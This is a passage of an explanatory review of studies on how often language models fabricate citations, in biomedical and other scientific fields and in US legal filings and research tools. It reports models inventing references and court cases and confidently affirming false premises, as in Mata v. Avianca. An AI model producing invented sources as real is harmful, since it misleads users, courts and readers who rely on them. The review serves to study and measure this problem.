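The largest single-field audit is by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They had previously identified 50 of the replaced references as fabricated, and the other 19 were real. In April and July 2026, they asked 26 models from eight developers, without web search, to supply each missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed number or DOI. Two versions of the prompt and repeated runs produced 24,518 usable responses.

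Software searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A record whose title scored at least 0.90 for similarity became a candidate, and a person checked that it wasn't a different paper with a similar title. If no candidate passed this check, the reference counted as fabricated. For the rest, the software looked up the identifiers. A reference was "verifiable" if at least one led to the right paper and a "partial match" if none did.

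| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Verifiable | 7,581 | 30.9% |
| Partial match | 2,948 | 12.0% |
| Declined to answer | 409 | 1.7% |

Fabrication rates by model ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined and had a rate of 13.0%.

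References were judged fabricated by title alone, so a real title with invented authors did not count. Only 51.7% of verifiable references that named individual authors had a correct author list, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Denny and colleagues count real titles with invented authors as fabricated. Their rule would raise the overall rate, possibly to 82% if every wrong author list and every partial match included invented authors.

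The models seldom reproduced the fabricated references that originally appeared in the 50 passages. The titles they generated had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the originals. Copying from training data, which Ansari suspected in one case, therefore seems to explain few of these fabrications.

### The rates side by side

The table lists these audits roughly in the order the tests were run. It includes a second economics audit from April 2025, in which Buchanan and colleagues reused their 2023 prompts on a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) gives the result.

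| Field | Audit | Model | References | Counts as fabricated if | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gravel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 59 | not in PubMed or on the journal's or organisation's site | 69% |
| Medicine | Bhattacharyya and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 115 | two researchers find no such work | 47% |
| Medicine | Athaluri and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3) | 178 | no part of the article turns up | 16% |
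| Migraine | *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* | ChatGPT | 115 | no real paper has the title | 66% |
| Radiology | Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | ChatGPT-3 | 343 | not found online | 64% |
| Nephrology | Suppadungsuk and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 610 | every element is false | 31% |
| Geography | Day | GPT-3.5 | 18 | the work does not exist | 94% |
| Psychology | MacDonald, reported by Dolan | GPT-3.5 | 300 | the DOI leads to no real document | 32% |
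| Economics | Buchanan and colleagues | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | all topics in the field's classification | the work does not exist | over 30%; over 20% |
| Finance | Erdem and colleagues | GPT-4o; o1-preview; Gemini Advanced | 150 each | title, authors, journal or year is wrong | 20%; 21%; 77% |
| Radiology | *Evaluating the reference accuracy of large language models in radiology* | six models | 480 each | not in three databases or on the web | 3% to 61% |
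| Economics | Economist Writing Every Day | GPT-4o with web search | same prompts as in 2023 | the work is not real | at least 33% |
| Diagnosis | Bridges and colleagues | GPT-4 | 201 | the work does not exist | 20% |
| Biomedicine | Topaz and colleagues | 26 models | 24,518 responses | no real paper has the title | 10% to 98% |

### How uncertain a small audit is

Geography has the highest rate of any early audit, but 17 fabrications among 18 references is a very small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of references and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

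$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=17/18$ and $n=18$, this gives $0.866\pm0.124$, or about 74% to 99%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give 84% to 105%, but a rate can't exceed 100%.

Even the Wilson interval is too narrow, because it assumes the 18 references are independent. They came from five papers, and a model with little information about a paper's topic is likely to get several of that paper's references wrong. A common correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of references per paper and $\rho$ is the correlation between references in the same paper. Here $m$ is 3.6, so if $\rho$ were 0.3, the 18 references would be equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 65% to 99%.

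In the biomedical audit, treating all 24,518 responses as independent would put the overall rate between 54.8% and 56.0%. Topaz and colleagues instead resampled the 69 passages and got an interval of 50.2% to 60.5%, about as wide as 360 independent responses would give.

Differences between specialties within an audit are often even less certain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that one of 10 immunology references was fabricated, compared with nine of 12 in pulmonology. The Wilson intervals (2% to 40% and 47% to 91%) don't overlap, but each specialty's references came from only three short papers, and these are the two most extreme results out of ten.

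### Why the rates do not rank the fields

Fabrication rates differ as much within a single field as between fields, so the table doesn't establish that geography is worse than medicine or that psychology is about as bad as nephrology. On the same radiology questions, one model fabricated 3% of its references and another 61%. Audits of the same model in the same field also disagree. The two medical audits of GPT-3.5, carried out two months apart, have Wilson intervals of 57% to 80% and 38% to 56%.

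Some of this comes from the choice of topics, which strongly affects a field's rate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had a model write papers on three themes in each specialty, all on the same day. In papers on healthcare disparities, 66% of the references were fabricated, compared with 34% in papers on recent advances. That gap is wider than the one between the two medical audits. The breadth of the topic also matters. When Buchanan and colleagues gave GPT-4 their most specific economics topics, only 57% of its references were real. In finance, GPT-4o made no errors in ten references on financial incentives, but eight of its ten references on cybersecurity in financial services had at least one.

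The number of references requested also varies, from one per passage in the biomedical audit to 50 per subfield in psychology. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents and found more invalid references when the citation requirements were stricter. This is some evidence that demanding references itself raises the fabrication rate, though 36 documents is a small sample. Naser's audit could not show whether it does.

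Fields also cite different kinds of work. Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books. If those rates held in every field, a field that cites only articles would have a fabrication rate of 73%, while one that cites articles and books equally would have a rate of 48%, even though the model would be no better at citing either type in the second field. An audit restricted to journal articles would miss this difference.

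The choice of databases can also favour some fields. In the biomedical audit, the researchers used OpenAlex to identify 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature. A search of PubMed alone would probably have missed them. More real works will look fabricated in fields whose literature is poorly indexed.

Differences in how strictly studies define fabrication can change the rate by more than many of the gaps between disciplines. Bridges and colleagues' rate is 20% for non-existent works but 65% if incorrect references count too. In the finance audit, Erdem and colleagues also scored each reference by how many of its four fields were wrong. Of GPT-4o's 150 references, 30 had errors, with 65 wrong fields in total. At most 11 of those 30 can have been wrong in all four fields, since 12 would account for 48 errors and the other 18 would add at least one each, making 66. Under the nephrology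 audit's rule, which requires every element to be false, GPT-4o's rate in finance would be at most 7% instead of 20%.

The table supports comparisons between models within a row. The radiology and finance audits each gave several models the same questions and applied the same rule to every reference, so the large differences they found between models are good evidence of how those models perform on those questions. The biomedical audit provides slightly weaker evidence because the number of responses and the passages covered varied by model. The table also shows that fabrication was common in fields with very different literatures, though not for every model.

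A fair comparison of fields would hold the model, the search setting, the number of references and the matching rule constant. It would also need topics of similar breadth, enough topics to account for clustering, and databases that cover each field about equally well. Naser's audit comes closest because it used the same ten models and the same style of prompt in four domains, but its domain rates rely on a threshold that misclassified many real references.

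## Invented cases in law

Law is missing from that table because researchers in the main legal studies did not ask models for lists of references. In one study, they asked about court decisions they had picked, and in another they asked commercial legal tools research questions. The rest of the evidence comes from the courts, which have issued more than 2,000 decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings.

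A legal citation usually identifies a court decision. In the United States and other common-law countries, earlier decisions can bind later courts, so lawyers cite them to show that the law supports their argument. *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436 (1966), names the two sides and tells the reader that the decision starts on page 436 of volume 384 of the *U.S. Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. A real paper may be missing from a database, but an official volume either has the case on that page or it doesn't. (Some decisions never appear in such a series, which complicates the check.)

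Opposing lawyers and judges also have good reason to check citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to find support for an injury claim against an airline, and their filing cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

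People with a reason to check citations don't always do so. In *Payne v. State*, a Georgia appeal reproduced on FindLaw, a prosecutor had used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order. The trial court issued the order in September 2025 with nine citations to cases that either do not exist or do not support the point. Six months later, the appeal court asked the state to explain the citations.

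### Questions about real cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district (trial) courts. They put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which could search. For nine of the 14 tasks, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records. The other five, such as stating a case's central holding (the legal rule it establishes), had no ready answer key, so they asked each question twice, for about 100 cases per court level, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but this method gives only a minimum error rate because consistent answers can also be wrong.

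On the nine tasks with an answer key, the models' error rates ranged from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). Neralla and colleagues say the legal evidence shows invented case citations in most model responses, but these tasks did not measure that. The table gives GPT-4's error rates when the prompt included a few worked examples, except in the last row, where it included none.

| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts | What a wrong answer is |
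|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% | a denial that a real case exists |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% | a wrong detail |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% | a wrong volume, series or page |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% | a wrong detail |
| Did it affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked | a false statement about the case |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% | a false quotation |
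| What is a case that it cites? | 83% | 96% | 93% | an invented case, or a real one it does not cite |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% | a false statement about the case |

Only the question about cited cases requires the model to supply a case name. The error rate for that question combines invented cases with real ones that the opinion does not mention, so the study gives no separate rate for invented cases. The pooled 58% also depends on the mix of questions. GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing on whether a court affirmed or reversed, so a study with more questions of that kind would have produced a different pooled rate.

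The first row may falsely reassure anyone who asks a chatbot to confirm a citation. Every case in that task was real, and some models did well partly because they tended to answer yes to everything. When Dahl and colleagues tested the models on invented cases, the same tendency produced wrong answers.

The models also accepted other false premises. When asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, GPT-4 answered as if the dissent existed for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. It gave a year of overruling for 53% of Supreme Court cases that had never been overruled. Asking for a case that supports a mistaken argument creates a similar risk, because a model can appear helpful by inventing one.

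Dahl and colleagues report no substantial difference between prompts with and without worked examples, but GPT-4 gave a false quotation for 0.1% of appeals court cases without examples and 64% with them. It is unlikely to have memorised a line from nearly all of 5,000 opinions. More probably, it declined to quote when it had no examples, which the study didn't count as an error, and the examples led it to answer. Frequent refusals also lowered Claude Opus 4.8's rate in the biomedical audit.

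On Supreme Court cases, the models' error rates fell sharply among the most prominent tenth, with prominence measured by how central each case is in the network of citations. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest. Among the appeals courts, they did well on cases from the courts covering California and New York but worst on cases from the one in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

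Error rates were also higher for lower courts, partly because of how the questions were set up. A citation reveals the level of the court, so a model asked which court decided a case had one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on citations, with higher error rates for higher courts.

Repeating a question does not reliably expose a wrong answer, because a model can give the same wrong answer again. Dahl and colleagues estimated each model's confidence by sampling ten more answers and counting how many agreed with its main one. All four models were overconfident, and GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points.

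### Research tools that search case law

Legal publishers sell tools that search the publishers' own databases before a model writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims with 202 preregistered questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers entered them by hand into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They used GPT-4 without search as a comparison.

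An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The Westlaw tool hallucinated in about 33% of its answers, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so in about 17%. With 202 questions, the Wilson intervals are roughly 27% to 40% and 12% to 23%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. All three tools did better than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and the Westlaw tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, which left it fewer chances to be wrong.

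These percentages are shares of answers, and one false sentence is enough for an answer to count, even if every case it cites is real. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. The tool had probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname. In the terms used for scientific papers, this is an unsupported citation. The Westlaw tool came closer to fabricating a source when it described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

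Searching for similar text isn't enough in law, because a passage can match the question perfectly and still come from the wrong state or from a decision that a later court has overruled. In one test, Lexis+ AI relied on a real case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, to describe a constitutional standard that the Supreme Court had since abandoned. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

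Magesh and colleagues' results don't refute the narrower claim that every linked citation leads to a real document. They object that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. This is a fair criticism of the advertising, but a study of fabrication needs to measure whether the cited documents exist, and the headline rates don't isolate that. The narrower claim may also have had exceptions, since their mid-2024 paper mentions a report of Lexis+ AI citing cases dated 2025.

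The rates are also old. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers finished testing the first in April 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still gives the hallucination rate of such systems as 17% to 33%, citing the study's 2025 journal version. There is no good current figure because controlled tests of the models and tools that lawyers use in late 2026 are scarce.

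### A brief with 57 bad citations

Counting misused cases as well as invented ones can greatly increase an error rate. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief in which 57 of 63 citations were defective. Jimenez, writing on a divorce-law website, introduces all 57 as "AI-fabricated" but counts only four entirely fabricated cases. Counting only those four lowers the brief's error rate from 90% to 6%.

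According to Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, the remaining errors the court found were false quotations from real cases, misstated holdings and made-up wording attributed to Nebraska statutes and court rules. One repeated citation, to *Kennedy v. Kennedy*, combined the name of a real unpublished opinion with a false volume, page, holding and quotations. That makes it a chimeric reference, though one could argue that the name identifies a real decision and the rest is error.

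The penalty in *Prososki v. Regan* was much heavier than in *Mata*. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline in March 2026, according to FindLaw. It temporarily suspended the lawyer the next month.

### The court-case database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases that July, and the database had 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

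Charlotin's collection includes cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. The collection is broad, and its early entries include a fine that a court imposed on a Brazilian lawyer over a fable co-written with ChatGPT, and a British incident that may never have led to a formal decision. In an Australian appeal, the judges found that the authorities did not exist but said only that the appellant had "perhaps" used a program such as ChatGPT.

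The database also counts cases rather than individual invented citations. The entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotations and seven of misrepresented case law, but it adds only one to the total.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). They often can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to look up a case. But their share of the cases doesn't show that they are more likely than lawyers to file an invented case. If they also submit most of the AI-assisted filings in the courts that Charlotin covers, they would make up most of the cases even if their AI-assisted filings included invented cases at the same rate as lawyers' did.

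Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, found that 1,492 (68%) of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026 were from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 cases by late October, but it uses a different counting rule that includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

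The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but some of the decline probably comes from delays in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 are assigned to the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. Charlotin has had less time to find cases from the latest quarters than from the first, so their counts will probably rise. Decisions also come months after the filings they discuss, as *Payne* shows, so a fall in late 2026 may reflect what people filed in the spring or earlier.

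### Why the count is not a rate

The database can show that invented cases reach courts, but not how often. Suppose people make $N$ filings in some period, a share $r$ of them contain hallucinated material, and each affected filing has a probability $d$ of ending up in the database. The expected count is

$$C = N\,r\,d$$

Only $C$ is known. A filing is counted only if somebody notices the problem, the court writes about it, the decision is accessible and Charlotin finds it. Charlotin told MPR News in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases.

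The 376 cases from the third quarter of 2026 are compatible with very different rates of affected filings. If there were one million filings and half of the affected ones reached the database, the rate would be 0.075%. With ten million filings and the same share reaching the database, it would be 0.0075%. With one million filings and only one in 20 affected filings reaching the database, it would be 0.75%. These inputs are invented for illustration, but nothing in the database rules any of them out.

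The trend has the same weakness. If judges get used to false citations and stop writing about them, $d$ and the count both fall, even if $r$ stays the same. Better checking software would raise the count. Charlotin now thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That may well be right, but the count alone can't support it.

An audit of published papers avoids this problem because the researchers know how many references they checked. Researchers could do the same in law by taking a random sample of filings from a court's records, looking up every citation and reporting how many of the cited cases do not exist. Legal citations are well suited to this because software can extract them and match them by volume, series and page, as Dahl and colleagues did with the open-source tool eyecite.

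### A false citation of unknown origin

In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief cited two fictitious cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes the decision, dated 4 December 2026. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly. She could not explain where they came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where the cases came from.

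Axis Intelligence, which keeps a tracker of AI failures, still listed the case among 48 documented incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. Its published method excludes decisions that identify false citations without establishing where they came from. The entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but misclassified the case.

The denial covers only the writing of the passage, so the cases could still have come from an AI search, a colleague's notes or another document. In *Prososki*, before the same court, the lawyer first denied using AI and later admitted it. Language models do produce invented cases with plausible names and citations, and AI may be the most likely explanation in *Smith*, but the decision doesn't establish that AI was used.

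*Smith* contains two fabricated references whether or not AI produced them, but their origin matters when estimating how many fabrications are due to AI. A database that includes only cases with an admission or a finding of AI use will miss some of these, while one that includes every invented case will attribute too many to AI. Courts have less need to determine the origin because, as the Nebraska court said in *Smith*, lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

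### Which findings apply to science

The effect of prominence probably applies to both law and computer science. In Dahl and colleagues' study, models were most accurate on the leading Supreme Court cases, and in computer science the references that models repeat most often are to famous papers.

A 58% error rate in law would mean something quite different from a 58% fabrication rate in medicine, partly because the sources are chosen differently. Dahl and colleagues asked models about specific cases sampled evenly across the years, so the sample contains many obscure cases that few lawyers would ever cite. In most prompted audits of scientific references, the model chooses which papers to list and can keep to those it recalls best.

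The results for legal search tools suggest that scientific audits could miss citations that are real but misused. A tool that links only to real papers would have a fabrication rate of zero, however badly it misused them.

Invented cases can also enter the record, much as invented papers end up in Google Scholar, because a judge who rejects an invented case by name puts that name in a real decision. UNC Law Library notes that legal databases have had to choose how to represent these cases. A search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the cases invented in *Mata*, can now lead to a real court opinion, and the reader has to open the opinion to learn that *Varghese* does not exist.

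## Which features of a field predict fabrication

In law, the models made the fewest errors on the most prominent Supreme Court cases. Models also seem to fabricate less on scientific topics that have highly cited papers, according to a few studies that asked the same models the same kind of question about several topics and checked every answer the same way. The evidence on open access and geography is weaker, and gaps in the databases account for some of the apparent differences between fields.

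These studies measure fabricated citations in model output. How many of them a field publishes also depends on how much its researchers use models. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.44 between model use and published fabrications across arXiv subfields.

### Four domains and forty areas

The ten models Naser tested had fabrication rates of 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. These rates average about 40%, close to Naser's overall rate, so they probably also include references that the models picked from a supplied list.

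The order of the domains is less certain than the large sample suggests. AI and structural engineering are 23.5 percentage points apart, but Naser counted "probable" matches as fabricated, and these make up 24.4% of all references. The gap could disappear if structural engineering had far more than its share of them. An older result supports part of the order. In tests for *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper about a literature search system, models without search fabricated 78% to 98% of the papers they cited and did worse in biomedicine than in computer science.

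Xu and colleagues made a finer comparison, of 40 areas of computer science based on arXiv's subject classes. They asked each of their 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in an area, "related to" an example paper named in the prompt. The prompt did not allow an empty list. They repeated each request often enough to get 120 references for every combination of model, area, list length and search setting. Their software extracted 331,809 references and checked each one by its title. The area averages ranged from 28.8% to 80.2%:

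| Area | Invalid references |
|---|---|
| Digital libraries | 80.2% |
| Other computer science | 75.4% |
| Networking and internet architecture | 73.4% |
| Emerging technologies | 69.4% |
| Artificial intelligence | 57.3% |
| Machine learning | 41.9% |
| Computer vision | 33.6% |
| Computational complexity | 32.2% |
| General literature | 31.5% |
| Data structures and algorithms | 29.8% |
| Computation and language | 28.8% |

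Xu and colleagues' results table mislabels several areas, so the names here follow arXiv's codes. Each average has a margin of error of about four points, so the order of areas with similar averages means little, but the range across all areas is far too wide to be due to chance.

An area that is hard for one model can be easy for another. In hardware architecture, 99.2% of Grok 4's references were invalid, compared with 8.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the lowest overall rates, 21.8%, but its rate in digital libraries was 97.2%.

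The example papers in the prompts probably account for some of the variation between areas. In general literature, arXiv's class for surveys, biographies and other miscellaneous writing about computing, the real title that models gave most often was "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models", a famous paper on image generation, presumably because the example was on that subject. In eight other areas, the most repeated title was a specialised paper that few people would call a landmark, such as "Green Traffic Engineering for Satellite Networks Using Segment Routing Flexible Algorithm" in networking. Models were probably repeating the example. Those eight areas average 61%, compared with 48% for the other 32, so some areas may look difficult because their examples were obscure. Grok 4's references in artificial intelligence were all invalid, and hand checks showed that it had stitched most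 of them together from the examples.

### The amount of literature

Naser suggests that models do better in fields with more text in their training data. AI research appears in preprints, blogs and open conference proceedings, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with fewer readers. This explanation is plausible, but Naser did not measure the training data. Ranking fields by number of published papers would also give a different order, since biomedicine has a much larger literature than AI.

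Xu and colleagues' results also count against the volume of a field's literature as the main explanation. Artificial intelligence has a huge literature, but its fabrication rate is above the 50.7% average for the 40 areas. Complexity theory and data structures are much smaller fields, with rates of about 30%. The titles that models gave most often in those two areas are standard textbooks, *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach* and *Introduction to Algorithms*. A model can more easily list real works if a field keeps citing the same ones.

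Comparing topics within one field reduces differences in publishing habits. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) compared three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is widely known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, least of all. In June 2025 the researchers had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each disorder, a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. They searched for all 176 references in five databases and search engines and on publishers' websites.

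| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

GPT-4o fabricated a much smaller share of its citations for depression than for binge eating or body dysmorphic disorder, which had almost equal rates. It also got the details of real papers wrong more often for body dysmorphic disorder, the least familiar of the three. Among references to real works, 64% were fully correct for depression, 60% for binge eating and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

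Linardon and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference in fabrication between disorders, but their test treats the 176 references as independent. The references came from only six reviews, about 29 in each. If references in the same review had a correlation of just 0.1, the clustering correction described earlier would reduce the effective sample to about 46 references, and the p-value would be roughly 0.17. The result is consistent with the idea that models are more reliable on well-studied topics, but six reviews from one model are weak evidence.

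### How often papers are cited

A paper's citation count roughly indicates how many reference lists in the training data contain it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a test of GPT-4.1 in computer science, found that citation count correlated strongly with accuracy. Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced bibliographic details almost word for word. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the start of this change at about 90 citations and near-perfect recall at 1,248, with widely varying results in between. The upper figure is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect cases, so it would change with the sample.

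When a model chooses what to cite, its real references tend to be famous papers, even if it could recall others. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, reduced this problem by choosing which citations the model had to fill in. They replaced the citations in the introductions of 166 machine learning papers with anonymous markers and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each marker. They could then compare each suggestion with the work originally cited there.

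About 64% of the suggestions matched a record in Semantic Scholar. Their median citation count was 1,257 higher than that of the works they replaced, and a bias toward highly cited papers remained after the researchers accounted for year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4's non-existent suggestions tended to replace the human authors' least-cited references. This is good evidence that rarity matters, because the researchers' choice of papers determined how obscure each target was.

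*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports a later, larger experiment by the same group, with about 274,000 GPT-4o references across disciplines. Models again strongly favoured highly cited papers, but this preference doesn't measure the fabrication rate in each discipline.

Citation counts are hard to compare between fields. In one set of the most-cited papers from leading journals and conferences, the median was 3,567 citations in medicine and 500 in quantum computing. A threshold of 1,000 citations measured in computer science may therefore be wrong for fields where even the best-known papers have fewer. A field's average citation count is also a poor guide to how often the papers relevant to a particular question are cited.

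### Facts seen only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for errors on rare facts. It concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from any pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. A paper's authors and page numbers are largely facts of this kind. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must hallucinate such facts at a rate close to the share that appears exactly once in its training data.

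The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how often the next item in a sample will be new. Suppose the training data contain $N$ mentions of facts, and $N_1$ of these facts appear only once. If we remove one mention at random, its fact disappears from the data only if that was its sole mention, which has probability $N_1/N$. The next fact has about the same chance of being new.

A calibrated model therefore has to reserve a probability of about $N_1/N$ for facts it has never seen. It can't tell which unseen facts are true, and for each true one there are many equally plausible false ones. Nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods, so

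$$\text{hallucination rate} \gtrsim \frac{N_1}{N}$$

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues apply the idea to questions and answers. They define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". Apart from some correction terms, a model's error rate is at least as high as the singleton rate.

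Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of papers from each of two fields. In the first field, 20 famous papers get 45 mentions each, 25 papers get two and 50 papers get one. Only 50 mentions are of papers seen once, so the theory predicts an error rate of at least about 5%. In the second field, 100 papers get six mentions each and 400 get one, so the predicted minimum is about 40%. The first field has a lower minimum because its mentions are concentrated on a few papers. Complexity theory and data structures may have low fabrication rates for the same reason.

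Kalai and Vempala note that references to articles and books tend to appear more than once, which leaves no statistical reason for training on text to produce false ones. Yet models often fabricate references, so something other than their theorem must explain many of the fabrications. This doesn't refute the theorem, which allows for errors from other causes.

A reference may have to appear many times in a model's training data before the model can reproduce it. If recall starts to improve at about 90 citations, a paper with five or ten is still effectively rare. Such papers are common. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sampled papers from the least-cited quarter of 40 leading journals and conferences, and their median citation count was between zero and seven, depending on the field.

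Prompts can add errors too, because the theorem assumes questions that resemble the training data, and a user can ask for 20 papers on a subject barely covered in that data. The theorem also describes the model before chat training, which can teach the model to admit ignorance or to answer anyway. The field comparisons match the direction the theory predicts, but none of them counted how often papers appeared in the training data, so they can't test whether fabrication rates follow $N_1/N$.

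### How recent the literature is

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the share of references that are invalid rises from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. New papers have had less time to be cited, and some appeared after the models' training ended. All ten models Naser tested also fabricated more when asked for recent work than for influential work. The rates for these two prompts conflict with Naser's overall rate, so only the direction of the difference is usable.

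The rise in Xu and colleagues' data probably overstates the effect of age, because each citation's year is the one the model wrote. Invented papers have no true date, and a model may tend to give them recent ones. Suppose a model recalls 20 real papers from each of two decades and invents 40 more, dating 10 to the earlier decade and 30 to the later. The fabrication rates would be 33% and 60%, even though the model recalled both decades equally well.

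Rao and Callison-Burch avoided this problem by choosing the papers themselves. They gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for a full reference to each. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for popular older ones. This accuracy figure reflects metadata errors as well as fabrication, and the popular papers were also far more cited, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a paper's age from that of its popularity.

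Training data can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, although both years fall after its stated knowledge cutoff of October 2024. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the drop to search services that had not yet indexed the newest papers.

Fields with newer literatures also don't reliably have higher fabrication rates. AI has one of the youngest literatures in science, but it had the lowest fabrication rate of Naser's four domains.

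### Open access

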